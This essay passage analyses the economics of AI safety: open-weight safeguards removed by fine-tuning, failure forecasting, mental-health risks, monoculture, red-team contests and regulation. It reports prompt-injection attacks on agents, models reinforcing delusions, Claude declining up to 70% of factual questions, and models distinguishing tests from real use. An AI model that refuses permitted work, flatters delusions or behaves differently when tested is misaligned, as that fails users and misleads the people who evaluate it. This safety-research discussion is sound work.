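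People disagree about how wide access should be. In a statement published by OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". But vetting can also let in an attacker. Wider access is worth that risk only if vetting tells attackers from defenders better than an automatic filter does, which seems plausible. However, one blocked investigation doesn't show how often filters hinder defenders or how many attackers they stop.

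Vetting customers also doesn't restrict the developer's own access. OpenAI and Anthropic had as few safeguards in place as anyone during their hacking tests, and the July disclosures came from those tests. Keeping outsiders away from a capability protects bystanders only if the developer can also contain it.

### Safeguards that a user can remove

Tiered access works only if the developer keeps control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can run them on their own machine. The developer then can't ban users or recall the copies. Users can leave out any separate filters. They can also undo refusal training, which is part of the parameters, by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

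Releasing a model for download has opposite effects on users and bystanders. Someone who downloads a model for medical advice wants good advice, so they will keep whatever protects them from bad answers. Since nobody can stop them from downloading the model, this benefit, which was a club good in a hosted model, becomes a public good. But a bystander's protection now depends on whether the person who means to harm them leaves the safeguards in place. That protection is still non-excludable, because the developer can't sell it to some bystanders and deny it to others, but the developer can no longer ensure that it exists.

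The safeguard still stops people who act on impulse or don't know how to remove it. But removal is non-rival, since any number of people can use the same stripped copy. If a skilled person spends $5,000 stripping a model of its safeguards and 1,000 scammers use the copy, the cost comes to $5 each. A safeguard therefore has to be hard to remove for the most capable attacker who is willing to share, which is a much higher standard than being hard for a typical attacker.

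Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such tampering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that methods applied after the main training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. To keep models from learning the dangerous knowledge in the first place, they filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities.

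That is a large improvement. An attacker can easily flip a model from refusing to complying if it already contains the dangerous information, but otherwise has to find the material and train the model on it. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so the method protects bystanders mainly from attackers who can't get the information elsewhere. It probably can't do much about fraud, because writing a convincing love letter requires no rare knowledge, and a model trained without any love letters would be of little use.

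Open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed ones, which limits the damage for now. But OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those used in the July break-in.

### When the model itself is the good

Zhang and Zhang's September 2025 paper classes language models as "quasi-public goods", which are non-rival but can be excludable. This is compatible with the claim that the safety of deployed models is a public good, because their term, like the United Nations' "digital public good", concerns who can use a model rather than who benefits when it behaves safely.

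Their measure of non-excludability is the average of two scores, one for the licence (0 for proprietary, 0.5 for restricted, 1 for open) and one for the price (0.2 for paid, 0.6 for a product with a free version, 1 for free). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are proprietary and have free versions, so each gets (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.30. Meta's Llama is free under a restricted licence and gets 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen is free under an open licence and gets 1.00.

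A score of 1.00 means that nobody, including scammers, can be shut out of Qwen. Zhang and Zhang also find that OpenAI's score on this measure fell from 0.85 for GPT-2, which anyone could download, to 0.25 for GPT-4, part of a trend they call "publicness decay". The same change made the model less of a public good, but it also let OpenAI filter requests, ban accounts and give bystanders protection that nobody could remove.

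The paper does count the risk of misuse, but only as one of three harms that feed into a separate score for effects on outsiders. Its theoretical argument leaves out the connection between misuse and openness altogether. The authors claim to prove that firms close their models more than is good for society. The proof compares a firm's choice with the best choice for everyone, and the gap between them is

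Δ = change in users' benefit + change in (good effects on outsiders − harm to outsiders)

as the firm makes its model slightly more exclusive. Users lose because prices rise, and outsiders lose because less knowledge spreads, so Δ is negative and the firm should open up. In the paper's equation for harm, however, the harm depends on the number of users, the firm's market share and its spending on safety. How open the model is has no direct effect.

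If closing a model keeps its safeguards in place, Δ should include that benefit, which offsets the losses to users and outsiders. Suppose that making a model more exclusive costs its users $50 million and deprives outsiders of $30 million in knowledge. If it also prevents $60 million of fraud, Δ is −$20 million and the firm should open the model up, as Zhang and Zhang conclude. If it prevents $100 million of fraud, Δ is +$20 million and the firm should keep the model closed.

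## How the scale of deployment changes the value of safety

How much a safeguard is worth depends on how much people use the model. Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that people use it N times, each use independent of the others. The expected number of failures is then Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the results are:

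| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) consider a model that receives a million queries a day and conclude that it would, on average, produce at least one harmful output daily. At a failure rate of one in a million, the average would be one a day, but the failures would not be evenly spread. About 37% of days would have none, and about 26% would have two or more. This variation hardly matters for the largest services. People send language models billions of queries a day, and at that volume the same failure rate means thousands of failures every day.

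### Harms that add up and harms that need to happen only once

If a model helps scammers take $500 from each of a thousand people, the total loss is $500,000, and preventing the thousandth fraud is worth as much as preventing the first. Expected harm of this kind is proportional to the expected number of failures. A safeguard that halves the chance of failure per use halves the expected harm at any scale, so it is worth ten times as much in a deployment ten times as large.

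Other harms depend mostly on whether a failure happens at all. Once one person has working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, he can copy them, so a second leak adds little. Halving p, the chance of failure per use, most reduces the chance of at least one failure when people use the model roughly 1/p times. At a million uses, lowering p from one in a million to one in two million cuts the chance of a leak from 63% to 39%. At a billion uses, the same improvement cuts the expected number of leaks from 1,000 to 500, but at least one leak remains practically certain. To bring the chance of any leak down to 1% at that scale, the developer would need a p of one in 100 billion, 100,000 times lower than one in a million.

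A modest safety improvement to a very widely used model can do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe. It helps much more if other defences stop most leaks from doing harm. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a leak, and only one leak in 10,000 reaches somebody able to use it, a billion uses lead to an expected 0.1 dangerous leaks. Halving the chance of a leak then roughly halves the danger.

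### Forecasting failures before they happen

In a real model, p, the chance of a harmful answer, varies widely between requests. The same request can also get different answers, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful answer. The share rose from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B. In small samples, Llama answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples per question the order reversed. Which of two models is safer can therefore depend on how often people ask.

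An automated judge scored the answers, and its rare mistakes matter in samples this large. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the questions would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Olmo's figure was only 18%, so the judge must err much less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but its mistakes could still account for some of the rise.

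Tests before release are usually far smaller than the deployment. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to predict failures from tests in which they do not occur. It uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with the harmful output. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion will probably both get a refusal in a test. Researchers can still tell them apart, because they can calculate the probability of any particular answer from the model's internal word probabilities.

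Their method uses only the ten most dangerous queries in the test and measures how fast the danger rises towards the top. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a regular pattern:

−log Q(n) = K / n^c

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches, and K and c are estimated from the test. As an invented example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6 (one in a million) and the top 0.1% have at least 10^−4.5 (about one in 32,000). The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5, as n grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by a quarter with each of the next two tenfold increases, it reaches about 2.5, so the forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is about one in 340.

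In the main experiment, a version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

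However, the average error over all settings was a factor of about 50, which implies that the forecasts outside the factor of ten were off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding on a release, and the method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

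Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries resemble later ones and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They never forecast to a deployment more than about 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect that forecasting billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, in which case test results could mislead even if the queries were a perfect sample.

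Angell and colleagues use fewer samples to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, then sample answers from that version. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, so an answer that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas the same number of ordinary samples would usually contain no failures.

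Finding out what a rare failure would look like is harder. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour, found that no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until the behaviour turns up and then fine-tuning the model on those examples. The sampling takes longer for rarer behaviours. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that Jones and colleagues' method can forecast its worst risks accurately. That would make it easier to decide whether to release the model, even if it were no safer.

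### ChatGPT users in a mental-health crisis

OpenAI has published figures that can be used to do the same arithmetic for ChatGPT. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of weekly users who show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It did not give the total number of users, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the shares by about 800 million. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. The last column applies the 2025 shares to a billion users, assuming the shares have not changed.

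| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, of 800 million | People, of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million users in February. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used that figure to estimate that over 1.35 million people a week have suicidal plans or intent.

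Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows together would count them more than once. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of something so rare. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. The system also misses some people in danger, so the true number could be higher or lower.

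A bad answer could be dangerous for these people, though most of them may have received a good one. OpenAI estimated that new safeguards and an updated model had cut the rate of answers that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. If 2% of the 1.2 million people had been getting such an answer each week, that would be 24,000 people, and the improvement would spare 15,600 of them. If the same proportions held for a competitor with 8 million users, the same work would spare 156.

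Later models seem to do better still. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, newer models followed the company's policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an independent evaluation of 77 versions of models from several developers. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases, so multiplying these rates by a billion users would be misleading.

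Most of the people this work protects are users, so it is largely a club good. According to Digital Trends, the cases that the Wall Street Journal linked to GPT-4o also include a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. These links do not establish that the chatbot caused any harm, but if it contributed, some of the victims had no part in the conversations.

### One weakness, many targets

The formula Np describes accidents but not attacks. Attackers search for weaknesses on purpose, and a weakness in one copy of a model is present in every copy.

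Suppose 1,000 companies run the same AI assistant and each has a 1% chance of a break-in this year, so the expected number of break-ins is ten. If the break-ins are independent, at least one is almost certain and more than 30 is practically impossible. If they all depend on one shared weakness, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. Police, banks and repair firms can probably cope with ten break-ins a year much better than with 1,000 in a week, so fixing the shared weakness is worth more than preventing ten independent break-ins.

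The number of deployments, counting each company's or person's installation as one, also affects whether attackers search for weaknesses in a model. Suppose a weakness costs $100,000 to find and yields $1 from each deployment the attacker can reach. The search is profitable only if the attacker can reach more than 100,000 deployments. More generally, an attacker with search cost F and a yield of r per deployment breaks even at F/r deployments.

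A model with 50,000 deployments may therefore go untouched for years and become a target at 200,000, even though its safeguards haven't changed. The developer can respond by making weaknesses harder to find, but at 500,000 deployments, raising the cost of finding one from $100,000 to $400,000 still leaves the attack profitable. Raising it to $600,000 removes the profit. Real attackers differ in skill, so the risk rises more gradually than these figures suggest, and some attackers don't care about money. Even so, a safeguard must get harder to break roughly in proportion to the number of deployments to keep deterring the same people.

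When the developer hosts the model, a fix also reaches every copy at once, and a larger service gives the developer more attacks to learn from. If the fix arrives when the attacker has reached a tenth of the deployments, he needs a million deployments, rather than 100,000, to break even. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a fixed version, but the old copies stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

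Reliance on one system is called monoculture, after the farming practice in which a single disease can destroy the whole crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing comparable to a disease strikes. In its theoretical model, firms choose among job applicants, and sharing an algorithm can make their choices worse overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one firm's judgement. Firms that judge separately don't all make the same mistakes.

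It is still unclear how much is lost this way. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there, but it leaves other models of monoculture to later work. Hiring may be a mild case, because when a firm passes over a good applicant, someone else usually gets the job and does it tolerably well. Nothing similar limits the damage when a fraud ring can use the same trick on every copy of an assistant.

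Spreading customers across several models helps only if the models have different weaknesses. Their ordinary mistakes are quite similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test, although neither company has announced a connection. It also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

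Yet all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the Colombian questions. Two models may often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, even if they are rarely both wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure. It calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one of them is wrong.

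*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) offers some support for the assumption of independence. Ali tested whether particular questions tend to be answered right or wrong together, as they would if they needed the same missing knowledge. Answers drawn independently from one model showed no such pattern, but one appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or a prompt with the same worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small Llama model. The formula Np may therefore describe accidental errors fairly well, but it is less reliable for a product that gives thousands of customers' assistants the same hidden instructions.

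These studies measured wrong answers rather than jailbreaks. They make it more plausible that one jailbreak would work on many models, but an attacker would still have to try it on each.

### How growth changes the developer's incentives

A one-time safety upgrade that costs $30 million adds one cent to the cost of each use if people use the model 3 billion times, and a hundredth of a cent if they use it 300 billion times. A large developer can therefore buy far more safety than a small one for the same cost per use, through refusal training and other one-time work. The computing for checks that run on every request doesn't get cheaper per use in this way.

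Tsoy's model of a supply chain supports part of this. The provider's return on safety work rises with the number of firms that use its model, because the work benefits all of them. With enough client firms, the provider may invest so much that they stop investing themselves. Total investment never falls as the market grows, but it grows more slowly than the market does. When the provider does all the safety work, its investment rises with market size M as

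M^(1/(1 + ρβ))

where β measures how quickly accidents fall as safety data accumulates and ρ how well the provider's data carries over to its clients' tasks. If both are 0.5, a market ten times as large leads the provider to collect 6.3 times as much data. Accidents per use fall by 37%, and the total number of accidents still rises 6.3-fold, because there are ten times as many uses. (The model covers ordinary errors such as unqualified advice and leaves out catastrophes.)

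A large firm can also have reason to pay for something that benefits its competitors. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a collective good to pay its whole cost alone. Suppose that AI scams cost the industry $200 million a year in lost customers, that each firm loses in proportion to its market share, and that a shared system for detecting scam rings would prevent the loss for $40 million a year. A firm with 30% of the market would save $60 million, so it would build the system even if nobody else contributed. If the market were split equally among ten firms, each would save only $20 million, so none would build the system alone, even though the industry as a whole would gain $160 million.

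Olson noted that the small members of a privileged group tend to benefit at the large member's expense. The large firm also stops improving the system too early, since it gets only 30% of the benefit from any further improvement.

But even a developer with a large share of the market may bear little of the harm to people outside the industry. In the example, the $200 million loss falls on AI firms, and the scammers' victims may lose another $1 billion. A developer with 60% of the market could contribute to 60% of the victims' losses and bear hardly any of them. Even a monopolist, which would suffer all the damage to the industry's reputation, would not directly bear the victims' losses unless a court or regulator made it pay.

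Growth alone therefore widens the gap between private and social value in dollars but not in proportion. In the fraud filter example, the developer stops at week 4 but should stop at week 24. If the model and all the benefits grow tenfold, the developer stops at week 40 but should stop at week 240. It still does a sixth of the right amount of work, but the shortfall grows from 20 weeks to 200. The net value of the missing weeks rises from about $0.2 million to about $2.3 million.

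The gap narrows if growth increases the developer's benefit from safety faster than everyone else's. This can happen because journalists and regulators watch a famous product more closely, and because injured people are more likely to sue a company that can pay. If the developer's benefit grew twentyfold while the benefit to outsiders grew tenfold, the developer would stop work at week 80, when the right stopping point would be week 280. It would do 29% of the right amount of work instead of 17%, and the loss would fall to about $1.5 million.

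A company can't lose more than it owns, so it bears a smaller share of the possible harm as that harm outgrows its worth. A developer worth $5 billion whose model could do $5 billion of damage has reason to take all of it into account, if courts would make it pay. If wider deployment means the same failure could do $50 billion of damage, while the company's worth only doubles to $10 billion, the company stands to lose only a fifth of the damage, even with full legal liability.

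Attackers can widen the gap long before a company reaches that size. A weakness that costs $100,000 to find and yields $1 per deployment becomes profitable to find and exploit when a model grows from 90,000 deployments to 110,000. If the attacker steals from the firms that run the model, those firms will complain to the developer or leave. If the attacker instead uses the firms' assistants to defraud people in their address books, the harm to outsiders rises sharply, but the developer may barely notice.

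## Who jointly produces the safety of a deployed model

Unlike the developer in the fraud filter example, real developers get help with safety work. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that ended the Cambodian scam, and firms that build a model into their products add their own safeguards. Ostrom (1996), in *Crossing the Great Divide*, called this co-production, in which people who do not belong to the same organisation contribute the inputs to one good or service.

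Her main success story is about sewers. In the 1980s José Carlos de Melo, an engineer from Recife in Brazil, proposed that residents of poor neighbourhoods dig and maintain small feeder pipes through their own yards or pavements, while a public agency arranged the large trunk lines under the streets. The feeder pipes cost about a quarter as much as in a conventional design. In Brazil alone, such systems came to serve 370,000 people. Each half depends on the other, since a carefully dug feeder pipe is of little use if it empties into a badly built trunk line.

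Ostrom's second case is primary schools in Nigeria. The villagers she met had shown they could organise by repairing roads and building community centres together. But the national government kept changing who paid for the schools and who hired the teachers, and it hardly consulted the villages. She concluded that officials were discouraging people from contributing.

One party can waste or hinder another's effort to make AI safer. A user's report of a dangerous answer does no good if nobody at the company reads it. When commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's log of the July break-in, their safeguards hindered somebody who was trying to help.

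### When only the joint result is visible

Co-production gives each contributor a reason to slack off, a weakness that economists first studied inside firms. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz used the example of two men lifting cargo into a truck to describe what they called team production. Anyone can see how much the men load together, but not how hard each one lifts, so either can slack off and bear only part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz's solution was a monitor who watches the others and keeps whatever is left after paying them, which gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully.

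Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that the problem doesn't depend on bad luck or confusion about the result. Suppose member i receives a share sᵢ of what the team produces. That member will work until

sᵢ × (value of a little more effort) = cost of that effort

The team as a whole does best if each member works until the full value equals the cost. The two rules match only if sᵢ is 1, but the shares of two or more people can't all be 1 if they add up to 1. Holmström proved that more complicated ways of dividing the whole output also fail. One solution is for an outsider to take some of the output if the team misses its target.

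Safety is harder still. Much of the benefit goes to bystanders, so the contributors' shares add up to less than 1.

Suppose a bank's chat assistant tells a stranger how much money a customer has. The model may have been too easy to fool, the bank may have given it access to too many accounts, or the customer may have shared a password. Each party can blame another. Records can often settle afterwards who was at fault, as when Anthropic went through its test runs and found three break-ins, so the comparison with lifting cargo isn't exact. Credit for success is harder to assign, because a year without incidents may mean that everyone did good work or that nobody attacked.

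### Six contributors to one assistant

The bank's assistant depends on at least six parties, each of which can add to its safety or undo some of what the others have added.

| Contributor | What it adds | How it can undo safety |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Refusal training, filters, account bans | Weakens a filter in an update |
| Cloud host | Secure storage of the model and its records | Lets an intruder copy the model |
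| Deployer (the bank) | Limits on what the assistant can see and do | Connects it to every account |
| Users | Reports of bad answers | Share logins or attempt jailbreaks |
| Outside testers | Discovery of weaknesses | Publish a weakness before there is a fix |
| Government institutes | Tests that may draw on secret knowledge, for example about weapons | Give false reassurance, so that others check less |

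Some of these contributions can replace one another. If the bank's assistant can read only the logged-in customer's account, even an attacker who fools it can't make it reveal anyone else's balance. The bank can set that limit without changing the model. It is much less able to make up for poor refusal training, since it can't retrain a closed model from scratch and has to add its own filters instead.

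A cloud host can reduce safety far more than it contributes if someone steals the model's parameters from it, because the thief can remove the safeguards, just as the user of an open-weight model can. The bank's limits would still protect its customers from its own assistant, but not from a scammer with a stolen copy of the model.

### What users and outside testers find

Outside testers can make a very large number of attempts to break a developer's safeguards. Anthropic paid attackers to test its older weapons filter, and in February 2025 it also opened a demonstration of the filter to the public for a week. About 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels. Anthropic paid $55,000 in total, or about $15 an hour, and most participants earned nothing.

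That is cheap for the developer. It also means a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of weaknesses, relies heavily on people who enjoy the challenge or want the reputation. Someone who looks for weaknesses for money can compare the prize with what a criminal would pay.

Zou and colleagues' *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger contest held the same year, in which participants attacked 22 AI agents 1.8 million times with planted instructions. More than 60,000 attempts, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. Attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others, so a report about one company's agent can help several companies.

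Rival developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. A developer that tests its own model may miss the same problems it missed when building it, and a competitor is less likely to share those blind spots. But a competitor also has a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to publish the tests along with the scores.

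Government institutes have found flaws in finished products. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a web browser. By combining them, an attacker could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day. Protecting users required both the institute's discovery and OpenAI's repair.

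People who are harmed are a less dependable source of warnings because they may not notice anything, as in at least two of Anthropic's three incidents.

Ordinary users contribute mostly without meaning to, because their conversations show the developer how people use and abuse the model. Suppose one conversation in 10 million contains a new kind of attack. The attack will appear about once every ten days on a service with a million conversations a day, and about ten times a day on a service with 100 million. The developer still has to recognise the attack, sometimes from a pattern across whole accounts, as with the invented people on dating apps.

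Some users contribute nothing of this kind. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't normally send its conversations to the developer, and some business customers have contracts that forbid the developer to keep theirs. They have good reasons to keep conversations private, because the records a developer could use to find a fraud ring also contain other people's medical questions. But they still benefit if the developer learns from everyone else's conversations and publishes a better model.

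### A developer and a specialist who take turns

The developer and the deployer are usually the two contributors with the most control over a product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model them as two players who take turns. The developer first decides how safe and how capable to make a general-purpose model. The deployer, a specialist such as a firm that adapts the model for hospitals, can then improve either quality further. They share the revenue, but each pays for its own work, and if either declines to take part, both get nothing. Before they start, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

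The main result already appears in a version with safety alone. Let x be the level of safety that the developer reaches and y the final level. The developer's work costs x² and the specialist's costs (y − x)², so each further step costs more than the last. The product earns y in revenue, which the two split equally:

developer's profit = y/2 − x²

specialist's profit = y/2 − (y − x)²

Without floors, the specialist gets half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. It adds safety until its marginal cost, 2(y − x), is also 1/2, so it adds 1/4 to whatever the developer has done. Knowing this, the developer also adds safety until its marginal cost is 1/2, at x = 1/4. Final safety is 1/2, and each earns 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16, or about 0.188.

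Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, just below the product's current safety of 0.50. The specialist must then reach 0.49 whatever the developer does. If the developer does nothing, the specialist has to do all the work, which costs it 0.240 and brings in 0.245. It still makes a profit of 0.005, so it does the work rather than walk away. The developer collects 0.245 for no work, which is more than the 0.188 it earns without the rule. So it stops working on safety, and final safety falls to 0.49.

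Lower floors reduce safety more, down to 0.375. A developer that does nothing earns half the floor, which exceeds 3/16 when the floor is above 0.375. Every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore makes the product less safe than having no floor, and one just above 0.375 removes a quarter of the safety. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 raises safety because the specialist has to reach it.

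| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last two rows have the same final safety but very different profits. With a floor of 1 on the specialist alone, the developer does just enough (x = 0.29) to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and takes all the profit. With a floor of 0.5 on the developer as well, each does half the work, which lowers the total cost because the first steps of safety cost each firm less than the later ones. Both firms earn more than they would without rules, and the product is twice as safe.

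Both would gain from an agreement, but the specialist would gain more by breaking it once the developer had done its part. Suppose the developer brings the model to 0.5 and the specialist promises to take it to 1. The specialist then earns 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75, compared with 0.25 if it keeps its promise. That would leave the developer with 0.125, which is less than it earns with no agreement, so it won't bring the model to 0.5 in the first place. This is Holmström's problem with two members who each get half the output. Laufer and colleagues describe rules on both parties as a commitment device, which each would be willing to pay for because it binds the other.

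Letting the two parties choose how to split the revenue doesn't prevent the backfire. In one case from Laufer and colleagues, the parties learn of the 0.49 floor and then agree on the split that gives the largest joint profit. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue and does half the work, and final safety is still 0.49. In a simulation of 49,686 games, some floors backfired under each of the three bargaining rules tested.

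The full model adds performance. Revenue now depends on both qualities, and work on one can make the other cheaper or more expensive. If s and p are the amounts of safety and performance that a party adds, its cost in a simple case is

s² + p² + 2csp

where c is positive if the two get in each other's way. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist always backfires as long as c is not too large for both parties. If buyers pay the same for a unit of either quality, c has to be below 1. If they pay four times as much for performance, it has to be below 1/4. Beyond that limit the parties may neglect safety altogether, and a floor can't reduce what isn't there.

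The specialist's earnings from performance also let the developer leave more of the safety work to the specialist. With c = 0 and equal prices, the specialist earns 3/16 from performance alone and will accept a loss of up to that amount on safety rather than walk away. The developer can then skip safety work entirely under any floor between 0.375 and 0.75. When the two qualities strongly interfere with each other, the parties in the simulations divide the work; if only one party faces a floor, that party handles safety and the other handles performance.

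The backfire depends on some debatable assumptions. One is that the specialist can raise safety or leave it alone but can't lower it, though further training to make a model more useful can weaken its refusals, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Another is that the regulator can measure safety on a single scale and punish any shortfall. "Better off" also refers only to the two firms, whose profits don't account for people outside the transaction. Those people would also prefer a safety level of 1 to one of 0.5.

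### One provider and many competing firms

Most developers of large models serve many firms, some of which compete with each other. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use the same language model to answer customers. An agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would lose the agency money or damage its reputation. The model's provider bears none of these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

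The game has four steps. The provider decides how much safety data to collect, and then each firm negotiates its fee. After that the firms collect further data of their own, and finally they decide how much to sell. A firm's effective amount of safety data is

k + (n + 1)^ρ

where k is the number of data points it collects itself and n is the number the provider collects. As before, ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how well the provider's data carries over. The "+ 1" stands for whatever safety the model has before anyone adds data.

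If ρ = 0.5, the second term is a square root. When the provider collects 9,999 points, each firm has √10,000 = 100 effective points without collecting any itself. It would have 1 if the provider collected none, so the provider saves each firm from collecting 99 points. If a data point costs the same everywhere, 9,999 points collected upstream cost as much as 99 points at each of 101 firms. With more than 101 firms, upstream collection is cheaper.

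But a mix of the two usually takes fewer data points than either alone, because each point the provider collects helps less than the one before. The first three double every firm's effective data from 1 to 2. The 9,999th adds only about 0.005 for each firm, so it is worth collecting only if there are at least 200 firms. The table shows how many points the whole industry has to collect for every firm to have 100 effective points.

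| Firms | Firms collect everything | Provider collects everything | Cheapest mix | Provider's part of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 9,999 | 974 | 24 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 9,999 | 4,374 | 624 |
| 101 | 9,999 | 9,999 | 7,549 | 2,549 |
| 200 | 19,800 | 9,999 | 9,999 | 9,999 |

The provider and the firms don't arrive at the cheapest mix on their own, because the provider is paid for only part of what its work saves them. Suppose there are 100 firms, each of which will make sure it has 100 effective points, and the provider can negotiate a flat fee equal to half of any saving. The cheapest plan is for the provider to collect 2,499 points and each firm 50, for a total of 7,499. But the provider stops at 624, so each firm has to collect 75 and the total rises to 8,124.

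In this example, the provider's underinvestment raises the cost of safety but doesn't reduce the level of safety, because the firms make up the difference. The firms would pay the provider to do more if they could act together, but each negotiates separately, and a firm that paid extra would also be paying for its competitors' safety.

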